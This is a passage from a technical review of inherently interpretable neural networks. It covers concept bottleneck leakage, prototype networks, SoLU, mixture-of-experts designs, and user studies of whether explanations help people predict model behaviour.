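*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* reports an experiment with networks that predicted the arthritis grade of a knee from only one of the ten concepts. Jointly trained networks had errors of 0.44 to 0.50, hardly worse than the 0.42 they reached with all ten concepts. Predictors given the true value of the single concept did worse, with errors of 0.59 to 0.80 depending on the concept. The networks' single score must therefore have carried information about the rest of the knee.

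The paper suggests training the two stages separately, so that the grade does not influence g's training. This greatly reduced the leakage but may not have eliminated it. When f was trained on the scores of an already trained g, the network still did better than the true concept in nine of the ten cases, by up to 0.09.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, explain how separately trained scores can leak information. They trained g to judge whether a handwritten digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5, using images that contained neither. They then trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only these two scores. The true answers to both questions were always "no", so the second network should have been right half the time, but it was right 69% of the time. A score depends on how close an image is to the boundary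 g has learned for a concept, so it carries information about the image even when the answer is clearly no. If a 9 scores 0.02 on "is a 4" and a 0 scores 0.001, a person would read both as "no", but the second network can use the difference.

Leakage gets worse when a concept is missing. Mahinpei and colleagues generated data with three independent yes-or-no concepts, where the right answer was "yes" if at least two of them were true. Any two concepts determine the answer only when they agree, which is half the time, so the best possible AUC from two concepts is 0.875. A jointly trained bottleneck with scores for just two concepts reached 0.999, so the scores must also have carried information about the third. Adding an unnamed score for the missing concept did not solve the problem, because the new score didn't reliably represent that concept and the named scores still contained information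 about one another.

Rounding every score to yes or no removes much of the hidden information. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports that rounding lowered accuracy to about 50% on data where the concepts were unrelated to the correct answer. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that enough yes-or-no answers, even to meaningless questions, can reveal a surprising amount about an image.

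The bird data have a different weakness because Koh and colleagues cleaned up the labels by majority vote. If most crows in the data had black wings, every crow got the label "black wings". A network can therefore recognise the species from any part of the bird and output that species' usual wing colour. The heat maps in "Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?" are consistent with this. They highlighted the whole bird for "wing pattern" and missed the leg for "leg colour", even in separately trained networks. The paper cautions that existing methods for making such maps may not suit concept bottlenecks, so the maps are only weak evidence.

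### Measuring leakage

A network's accuracy doesn't reveal leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) notes that leakage does not directly affect performance. Its example is a network that encodes the name of a basketball team in its score for "young" because this helps it recognise men. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) compares pairs of networks with similar accuracy but different amounts of leakage.

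Researchers therefore measure leakage with mutual information, written I, which states how much one quantity reveals about another. If C is the true concept, Ĉ the network's score for it and Y the correct output, *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines task leakage as the case where

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

In the X-ray example, leakage means that the score for "bone spur" gives more information about the grade than the presence of a bone spur does. Leakage can keep a network accurate when its designers have left out a concept. That helps people who only want the right answer, but not a radiologist who wants to know the reason for it.

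A low leakage score isn't necessarily good either. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports task leakage of 0.052 for the standard bottleneck and 0.098 for a version that represents each concept by a vector. A design called ECBM scored only 0.002, but it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts. Its concepts are clean because the answer doesn't depend on them. (Each figure comes from a single training run.)

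### Language models with named concepts

Since 2024, developers have built concept bottlenecks into language models. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) presents CB-LLM, which scores a text on a set of concepts and classifies it from those scores with one final layer. Its developers claim that it matches an ordinary model's accuracy, gives faithful explanations and can handle data sets of more than 500,000 texts. *Concept Layers* (2025), by other researchers, points out that CB-LLM needs another language model to propose its concepts, which are specific to one task. That criticism concerns the design, and the claim of faithfulness still needs an independent test. The final layer does show how each score affected the answer, but a score could carry information beyond its named concept, as it can in an X-ray network.

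Writing text is harder than classifying it, because no list of concepts covers everything a sentence might need. According to *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, CB-LLM adds an unnamed path alongside the concepts and uses adversarial training to remove information about the concepts from it. One network is trained to detect the concepts in the unnamed path, while another is trained to make that detection fail. Koh and colleagues suggested something similar in 2020 to keep corrections effective. However, adversarial training can only remove what the detecting network can find, and it doesn't prevent other information from entering the scores for the named concepts.

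The company Guide Labs released a much larger model in February 2026. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) says the model has 8 billion weights and was the first that could trace any token it writes to the input, to its training data and to concepts a person can understand. It also says users can strengthen or suppress a concept without retraining the model. The company claims that the model performs about as well as models trained on two to seven times as much data. In *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026), Guide Labs reports finding thousands of concepts it had not explicitly trained the model to learn, including one for British spelling and one for broken Unicode. Its technical report from June, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), says that both capability and interpretability improved as the company increased training computation about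 a thousandfold.

All these results come from the developer. The software package doesn't include the training code, so outsiders can examine the model but can't easily train a version without concept labels to compare it with. In a forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, a reader objects that training a model's internal activity to match labelled concepts could make it look interpretable even if those concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. The reader doesn't test this.

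The online *Steerling-8B Demo* describes the model's internal vectors as combinations of known and unknown concepts, and Guide Labs' package page also mentions a small correction term. Suppose the word "tumour" gets a score of 5, with 1 from the known concept "medicine", 3.8 from unknown concepts and 0.2 from the correction. "Medicine" would have contributed to the choice of word, but it would explain only a fifth of the score. An independent test should therefore measure how much of the output comes from the known concepts and how removing them changes the text.

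### Resemblances that people cannot see

Prototype networks don't need concept labels, because they compare parts of a photograph with stored parts of training images. *This Looks Like That* (2018) introduced the best-known version, ProtoPNet. To check what the prototypes meant, its designers found the image patches that best matched each one. One prototype matched the heads of black-footed albatrosses, another the yellow wing stripes of golden-winged warblers, and a third the feet of a gull. The designers report that a prototype's closest matches generally show the same thing, and that ProtoPNet was somewhat less accurate than the best networks of the time.

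However, ProtoPNet compares vectors, and patches with similar vectors don't have to look similar to a person. Suppose the prototype for an albatross head has the vector (2, 1). Another head, photographed in different light, has (2, 4), and a piece of wing has (2, 1.5). The other head is at a distance of 3 from the prototype and the wing is at 0.5, so the network treats the wing as the better match. It would then explain its answer by showing the user the prototype head next to the wing, which would accurately reflect the calculation but make no sense to her.

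In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) misled the comparisons made by the prototype network ProtoPNet in two experiments, one using specially designed noise and the other using the traces that JPEG compression leaves in an image. Specially designed noise can fool many image classifiers, so the JPEG result is more worrying for ordinary use. For example, photographs from two hospitals might be compressed differently, and a prototype network could match the compression while appearing to match a symptom.

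When the network matches a head to a wing, the user can at least see that something is wrong. But if it matches two heads because of how the images were compressed, the explanation will look convincing.

### Softmax linear units

Language models would need far too many concept labels or stored examples to cover everything they represent. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to make the neurons in their feedforward layers easier to read by changing a single function. These researchers, most of them at Anthropic, replaced the function that calculates each neuron's output with

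SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

where x is the list of all the neurons' inputs in a layer, and the multiplication is entry by entry. Large values suppress small ones. With four neurons, (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes about (1.9, 0, 1.9, 0). A concept that uses one neuron strongly survives almost unchanged, while a concept spread over several neurons shrinks, so training has a reason to give each concept its own neuron.

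SoLU alone made a model perform only as well as an ordinary model 30% to 50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues fixed this by adding layer normalisation, which subtracts the average of the values and divides by their standard deviation. With it, models with up to 50 billion weights performed as well as ordinary ones of the same size.

Three of the researchers spent one or two minutes on each neuron, looking at the passages that activated it most strongly. They marked the neuron as interpretable if one idea explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. They judged 60 neurons from each model without knowing whether the model used SoLU. In models with 1 to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% without SoLU to about 60% with it. One neuron responded to numbers only when they counted people, and others responded to the word "die" only in German, Dutch or Afrikaans.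 About half of the gain came from layer normalisation, judging by a 16-layer model that had it without SoLU.

In the largest model, with 64 layers, the share rose only from 33% to 42%. With 60 neurons from each model, the difference is about five neurons, which could be chance. Elhage and colleagues thought larger models might represent ideas that take longer than two minutes to recognise, or that SoLU might work less well in them.

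The researchers were more worried that layer normalisation lets the suppressed concepts back in. The table shows a concept that uses one neuron and another spread over two.

| Input | After SoLU | After layer normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) |
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0) | (1, 1, −1, −1) |

After SoLU, the second vector is about a seventh as long as the first. Normalisation then gives both a length of 2, so they can affect the next layer equally. Someone who reads the neurons before normalisation would see only weak activity for the second concept and might ignore it.

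Elhage and colleagues examined a neuron in a model using the SoLU activation function that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", especially for parts of the body. One of them informally sorted about a thousand examples, knowing which were which, and found that after normalisation, the neuron's weak activations were much more likely to come from unrelated text. They concluded that SoLU probably makes some concepts easier to read and hides others more deeply, but still considered it an improvement.

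They later lost confidence in the measurement too. A neuron's strongest activations may all have one meaning while its weaker ones have several, especially if the design encourages large activations to have a single meaning. The rise from 35% to 60% therefore shows that more neurons have a clear main meaning, but not how many have only one.

### Why sparse activity is not enough

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) argues that letting very few neurons be active at once, so that no concept can spread over several of them, isn't enough to give each neuron a single concept.

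A neuron with two meanings can give a lower loss than a neuron with one, so training can favour it even when only one neuron is ever active. Suppose a model has one spare neuron and two equally common kinds of text that never occur together, Korean and web addresses. For simplicity, each has a single correct next token. If the neuron responds only to Korean, the model can predict the Korean token almost perfectly, with a loss near 0. In web addresses it has to guess, and if it gives the right token a probability of 1%, its loss is 4.6. The average loss is then 2.3. If the neuron responds to both, the model can give each of the two tokens a probability of 50%, and the loss is 0.69 in both kinds of text.

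With more neurons, the contexts in this example would not need to share them, but real text probably has more kinds of context than any practical layer has neurons. Bricken and colleagues instead used a post-hoc method, applying a sparse autoencoder to a trained one-layer transformer to extract readable features.

### Experts designed to be readable

A mixture-of-experts model offers a cheaper way to add neurons. It replaces a feedforward layer with several smaller networks, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. The output is

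ŷ = Σⱼ ωⱼ fⱼ(x)

where fⱼ is an expert and ωⱼ its weight, which is zero for every expert the router doesn't choose. The layer can have many neurons without using them all at once. Developers adopted this design to save computation, but some hoped it would also give each expert a clear speciality.

*Multilinear Mixture of Experts* (2024) tested this in image classifiers by removing one expert at a time and measuring the share of accuracy lost for each class. If accuracy on limousines falls from 80% to 20%, the loss is 0.75. Removing a perfectly specialised expert would cause a loss of 1 for one class and 0 for all others. Experts came closer to this in layers with more experts, while one expert in a layer with fewer handled images of alligators, limousines and a quilt. Removing an expert shows which classes depend on it, which is better evidence of its role than the images it responds to.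 But the test measures specialisation only by class, so an expert that recognised wheels in every kind of vehicle would look unspecialised.

*Monet* (Park, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to language models, partly because explaining a model with sparse autoencoders had reduced its performance. According to an outsider's explanation, *Monet* has about 250,000 experts per layer, with specialities such as Python or biology. The explanation also includes the claim that a user can remove one ability without harming others.

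Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, compared several such designs, including their own, MoE-X. They trained small language models on records of chess games, because the position on the board provides a known set of concepts. For each property of the board, such as a knight on a certain square, they found the neuron that detected it best and calculated its F1 score. Coverage is the average of these scores over all properties. Reconstruction measures how well the board position can be recovered from the neurons together.

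| Model | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dense model (GPT-2 design) | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| SoLU | 0.306 | 0.343 |
| Monet (better of two versions) | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| Ordinary mixture of experts (Switch) | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.428 | 0.840 |

SoLU and Monet, both designed for readability, did worse than the ordinary dense model. However, a rival ran the test on a small chess model and scored neurons, whereas the main claim for Monet concerns whole experts. Even so, Yang and colleagues have a point that many claims of improved interpretability lack strong empirical support.

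The coverage scores are also hard to compare. Yang and colleagues gave every model the same number of active weights, so the dense model had 4,096 neurons in the layer while Switch and MoE-X had 16,384. Coverage uses the best neuron's score for each property, and the best of 16,384 tends to score higher than the best of 4,096 even if individual neurons are no easier to read. In a preliminary experiment, a dense model with 8,192 neurons scored 0.53, higher than MoE-X, though other settings may have differed.

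MoE-X adds two features to an ordinary mixture of experts. Its neurons use a function called ReLU, which sets negative values to exactly zero, and its router prefers experts that will have few active neurons. Running every expert to count them would take too long, so the router estimates the number as

D · Φ(μ / σ)

where D is the number of neurons in the expert, μ and σ are the estimated mean and standard deviation of their inputs, and Φ gives the probability that a normally distributed input is positive. With 2,048 neurons and a mean one standard deviation below zero, it would expect about 325 to be active. The estimates matched the real counts closely, but the router hardly affected readability. ReLU alone raised reconstruction from 0.734 to 0.829, and adding the router raised it to 0.840. Neither changed coverage much.

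For ordinary text, Yang and colleagues had a language model describe each neuron and then use the description to predict which passages would activate it. They drew the passages from every level of activity, which avoids the weakness in the SoLU test. The small MoE-X scored about as well as a sparse autoencoder attached to GPT-2 Small. A medium-sized MoE-X scored higher, but they still compared it with the autoencoder on GPT-2 Small. An advantage of MoE-X is that people can read the model itself, without an autoencoder. Running GPT-2 Small's activations through the autoencoder raised the model's perplexity on web text from 22.8 to 31.6. The small MoE-X reached 19.4, though with somewhat more active weights than GPT-2 Small.

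Ordinary mixtures of experts may already be easier to read than dense models. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) trained simple classifiers to detect concepts from a limited number of neurons in OLMo language models. In mixtures of experts, one neuron was often nearly as good as many, while single neurons in dense models did much worse. This fits Switch's high score on chess. But a neuron that detects a concept well on the test texts may also respond to things the texts don't contain, and detection doesn't show that the model uses the neuron.

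### What the failures have in common

A network that loses accuracy under a restriction tends to regain it through whatever the restriction doesn't control. Joint training reduced the bird bottleneck's errors by letting the concepts change to suit the task. Layer normalisation restored the performance of SoLU models, and Elhage and colleagues believe it did so partly by amplifying concepts that SoLU had suppressed. In both cases the network kept its readable parts but became harder to understand. A restricted network that matches an ordinary one's accuracy may well organise its knowledge better, but researchers should first check whether it relies on information that its labels don't describe.

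The usual checks tend to miss this information because they rely on clear cases. People judge a prototype by its closest matches and a neuron by its strongest activations, and they round a concept score to yes or no. But the next layer receives the exact values, including the weak ones. In one network, a score of 0.02 for "is a 4", which a person would read as "no", still helped classify digits as odd or even.

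## Whether people understand these networks better

Most of the tests described so far compare an explanation with the network. Designers also want explanations to help people, for example to predict a network's output or notice its mistakes, and only studies with human participants can show whether explanations do this.

### Attention that people find sensible

Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019), in *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, asked people to judge attention weights directly. Their recurrent classifiers each had one attention layer and classified how one party in a sentence feels about another. For "I respect my collaborator", the right answer is "positive". They trained one classifier only to give right answers, and the other also to attend to the words that people had marked as the reason, such as "respect".

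In about 700 ratings of sentences from the MPQA collection, crowd workers found ordinary attention weights sensible 87.9% of the time and weights trained on human reasons sensible 93.3% of the time. They preferred the weights trained on human reasons in 34.7% of comparisons and the ordinary weights in 18.0%, and had no preference in the rest.

The researchers then checked whether the more popular weights pointed to the words the classifier used. They used occlusion to find the word that most affected the classifier's confidence, then added up the attention on all the words ranked above it. For example, with weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the total is 0.7 if the most influential word ranks third. A random ranking should average 0.5. The weights trained on human reasons scored 0.688, slightly worse than random. A person following them would have had to check about 17 words to find the most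 influential one.

The weights were therefore plausible without being faithful. The raters could compare the highlighted words only with their own reading of the sentence, not with the classifier's calculation. They also saw only sentences that both classifiers had classified correctly, so the ratings don't show how plausible the weights look when a classifier is wrong.

An explanation can have both qualities. In another collection, the same training reduced the attention above the most influential word from 0.78 to 0.10 for correct predictions. The reasons marked in that collection averaged fewer than two words, compared with more than four in MPQA. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the longer reasons included words the classifier didn't need.

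### Predicting a network's mistakes

*Understanding AI from the Inside* suggests measuring how much an explanation helps people predict what a model will do:

utility = P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it)

This doesn't measure faithfulness either, as Jacovi and Goldberg's example of the misleading highlights showed, but it does measure something users need.

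Attention maps did badly on this measure in two studies of networks that answer questions about photographs. In *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018), 280 crowd workers predicted either whether the network would be right or exactly what it would answer. Each worker saw one question paired with 100 photographs, the first 50 for practice.

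Workers who got no feedback during practice correctly predicted the network's success or failure 62.7% of the time, compared with 58.3% for always guessing "success". Telling workers the result after each practice photograph raised accuracy by 13.1 percentage points. Feedback also raised accuracy on the harder task of predicting the network's exact answer, from 21.3% to 51.1%. Attention maps made no significant difference, with or without feedback. The workers were divided among many conditions, so the study could have missed a small benefit. But they clearly learned more from 50 examples of the network's behaviour than from the maps. The researchers found it easy to imagine patterns in the explanations when they tried the tasks themselves.

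Ray, Cogswell and colleagues repeated the success-or-failure task with a transformer in *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions* (2021). People were right 57.18% of the time without attention maps and 56.87% with them, a utility of −0.31 percentage points.

They also found out why. People expected a right answer when the map highlighted the relevant part of the photograph, but the maps' rank correlation with where humans look was about the same for right answers (0.32) and wrong ones (0.31). A network can attend to a dump truck and still call it a pickup. The maps averaged all the heads in the last layer, where the vectors already mix information from many positions, so a better way of combining the weights might have helped more.

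Ray and colleagues improved people's predictions by 30% with better-chosen attention maps and maps highlighting regions where the network is likely to go wrong. An additional module trained to predict failures produces the second kind of map, so attention alone doesn't account for the gain. Alipour, Schulze and colleagues (2020) also report in *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering* that explanations helped people predict a network's accuracy, especially when the network was wrong. They tested several kinds of explanation, so this result doesn't establish how much attention maps alone would help.

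### Heat maps and trust

Jain and Wallace showed that attention often doesn't match other measures of importance. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) asked whether attention at least increases people's trust when it does match them. They chose bird photo classification because earlier studies had reported such a match for images.

The researchers divided 180 students into nine groups. One group saw only the network's predictions, and each of the others also saw one kind of explanation. The researchers measured justified trust, which is high when people expect the network to succeed on images it gets right and to fail on images it gets wrong. They based their measure of reliance on the sum of these two kinds of correct expectation.

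The five groups that saw heat maps did not differ significantly in trust or reliance from the group that saw no explanations. Groups did better if they saw either how much a named concept, such as stripes, mattered to the prediction or how the image would have to change to get a different prediction. Students rated the usefulness of the heat maps between 1.5 and 2.1 on a scale from 0 to 9.

The paper's title overstates its results, however. Akula and Zhu used VGG-16, a convolutional network with no attention layer, and produced the "attention" maps with post-hoc saliency methods such as Grad-CAM. The results therefore apply to attention weights only if people interpret maps of those weights the same way they interpret saliency maps. That seems likely, but Akula and Zhu did not test it.

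### Prototypes compared with heat maps

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) compared four kinds of explanation in 19 studies with 50 crowd workers each. Grad-CAM explains an ordinary network after training. The other three come from networks designed to be interpretable: BagNet adds up evidence from small regions of the image, ProtoPNet compares parts of the image with prototypes, and ProtoTree arranges prototypes in a decision tree.

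In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. In another, they saw explanations for four possible answers and tried to choose the right answer. The researchers hid the class names so that participants had to rely on the explanations. The table shows the results for birds. Guessing would give 50% in the first two columns of results and 25% in the last two.

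| Method | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Right answer chosen when the network was right | Right answer chosen when the network was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% | 32.0% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% | – |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% | – |

Participants accepted more than half of the wrong predictions with every method. They accepted the smallest share with ProtoPNet, but Grad-CAM helped them most in choosing among four answers when the network was right. The built-in explanations therefore had no general advantage over Grad-CAM, a post-hoc method.

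People can struggle to use an explanation even when it accurately describes a network's calculation. BagNet always predicts the class whose heat map has the highest total, so to identify its prediction, participants only had to pick the most strongly coloured of four maps. They identified it 50.4% of the time when BagNet was right and 30.0% of the time when it was wrong.

Part of the problem with the prototype networks was that people judged similarity differently from the networks. Participants' ratings had a correlation of only 0.06 with ProtoTree's similarity scores, and Kim and colleagues found no significant correlation for ProtoPNet. This fits the earlier evidence that these networks can match parts that look different to people.

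The studies can't show whether the explanations were better than no explanation, because every group received them. With the class names hidden, a group without explanations would have had no information to base its answers on. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) also objects that HIVE hid the similarity scores and separated the prototypes by class, although many such networks don't use prototypes that way. This may have put ProtoPNet at a disadvantage. However, the full explanations are long, and people in pilot studies were overwhelmed by ProtoTree's, which involve up to ten decisions. The main study asked participants to make only the last two.

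Participants still wanted explanations. On average, they would switch to a network without them only if it was 6.2% more accurate for low-risk uses and 10.9% more accurate for high-risk ones.

### Capsules and concepts with names

There is one small study of a capsule network, *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (Gallée, Lisson and colleagues, 2024). It tested a network that judges whether lung nodules are malignant. Each capsule represents a named attribute of the nodule, such as roundness, and learns it from radiologists' scores.

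Six radiologists assessed 36 nodules. For a third of the nodules, they saw only the network's prediction. For another third, they also saw the attribute scores, and for the rest, they saw a full explanation with both the scores and typical images for each attribute. Half of the predictions in each group were wrong. When the network was right, the radiologists were most accurate with the full explanation. When it was wrong, the full explanation made them less accurate than the prediction alone, and their confidence in the network tended to rise with the amount of explanation. Five of the six nevertheless said the attribute scores helped them.

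The network normally gets 93% of nodules right, so in practice the explanations might help more often than they harm, while making the remaining errors harder to catch. But the study included only six radiologists, who saw a single slice of each scan instead of the three-dimensional images they normally use. It also didn't compare the network with one without capsules. Because human labels determined what each capsule meant, the study provides evidence about named attributes and typical images, but not about whether routing makes a network easier to understand.

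Named concepts can also teach people how a model behaves. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), lay participants could change a model's concepts and see the effect. Over time they made fewer changes and eventually remembered the concepts better, which suggests that they were learning. Losing interest could also explain the fewer changes, but participants still made more changes when the model's concepts were wrong than when they were right. They nevertheless reported giving little weight to the model's predictions.

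### Single units in older and newer networks

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested whether people can predict what activates a single unit. Crowd workers saw nine images that activate the unit strongly and nine that activate it least, then chose which of two new images would activate it more. The study covered at least 84 units from each of nine networks and collected 76,000 responses that passed quality checks.

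When the examples were photographs, people were right about 80% of the time for every network. The newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer ViT, did slightly worse than GoogLeNet, which dates from 2014 and has only 6.8 million weights. Most differences between networks were not statistically significant. The researchers designed the study to detect differences of about ten percentage points, so smaller ones may exist.

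Some of the comparisons say more about architecture than others.

| Comparison | What differs | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt and ViT | Convolution or attention, at a similar size | The closest to an effect of architecture, though training methods may also differ |
| GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-201 | The arrangement of layers, as well as depth and size | An effect of the whole design, but not of one feature |
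| ResNet-50 and WideResNet-50 | Width, and therefore size | An effect of making the same design larger |
| GoogLeNet and ConvNeXt or ViT | Architecture, size and training methods | Whether newer networks are easier to read, but not why |
| ResNet-50 or ViT and its CLIP version | Training data and objective | An effect of training |
| ResNet-50 and its robust version | Training against deliberately misleading images | An effect of training |

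Training made a difference in one case. When the examples were computer-generated images instead of photographs, people did significantly better with the robust ResNet-50 than with the ordinary one.

The comparison between ConvNeXt and ViT reveals little about whether people can understand attention itself. The researchers tested only units in ViT's feedforward layers, using only photographs, and did not show people its attention weights.

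Even the score of 80% overstates how well people understand the units, because the two new images came from the extremes of a unit's activity. The researchers repeated the test on two networks with slightly less extreme images, from the 99th percentile. Accuracy fell sharply when the examples were photographs, and almost to chance when they were generated images. The test of SoLU neurons had the same weakness.

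*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) uses computed measures of interpretability that its researchers checked against human judgements. By these measures, vision transformers and smaller, less accurate convolutional networks usually score lower than other networks, and a training penalty that encourages sparsity improves interpretability overall. Zimmermann and colleagues had found no meaningful relation between how sparsely a unit was active and how well people understood it. The two results are compatible because Zimmermann and colleagues compared units within existing networks, whereas training a whole network to be sparse may change what its units represent.

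### Models small enough to work through

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,000 participants to work out a model's output for a given input and to predict how a small change in the input would affect it. Accuracy fell as the number of operations in the calculation rose. The results support Rudin's case for simple models and fit the common view that decision trees and logistic regression (a weighted sum turned into a probability) are easier to understand than neural networks.

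More recent studies of restricted models are small. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) tested models that add up the effects of separate features, some of which depend on conditions. Its 25 participants answered 83.2% of the warm-up questions about an artificial example correctly. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) states that there is limited evidence that explanations help people find a model's errors. Its pilot study had 42 participants and used an explainable model of bike rentals. The researchers trained the model on so little data that people could outperform it. The pilot mainly tested the design of a larger study.

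The string-closing circuit in a weight-sparse transformer has only nine edges, so people might do well on a test like Slack and colleagues' when using it. But the studies described earlier did not test whether anyone besides the researchers could use a circuit to predict the model's behaviour. A researcher could show people the bracket-counting circuit, ask them which lists the model will close wrongly, and compare their answers with those of people who had seen only examples of the model's output.
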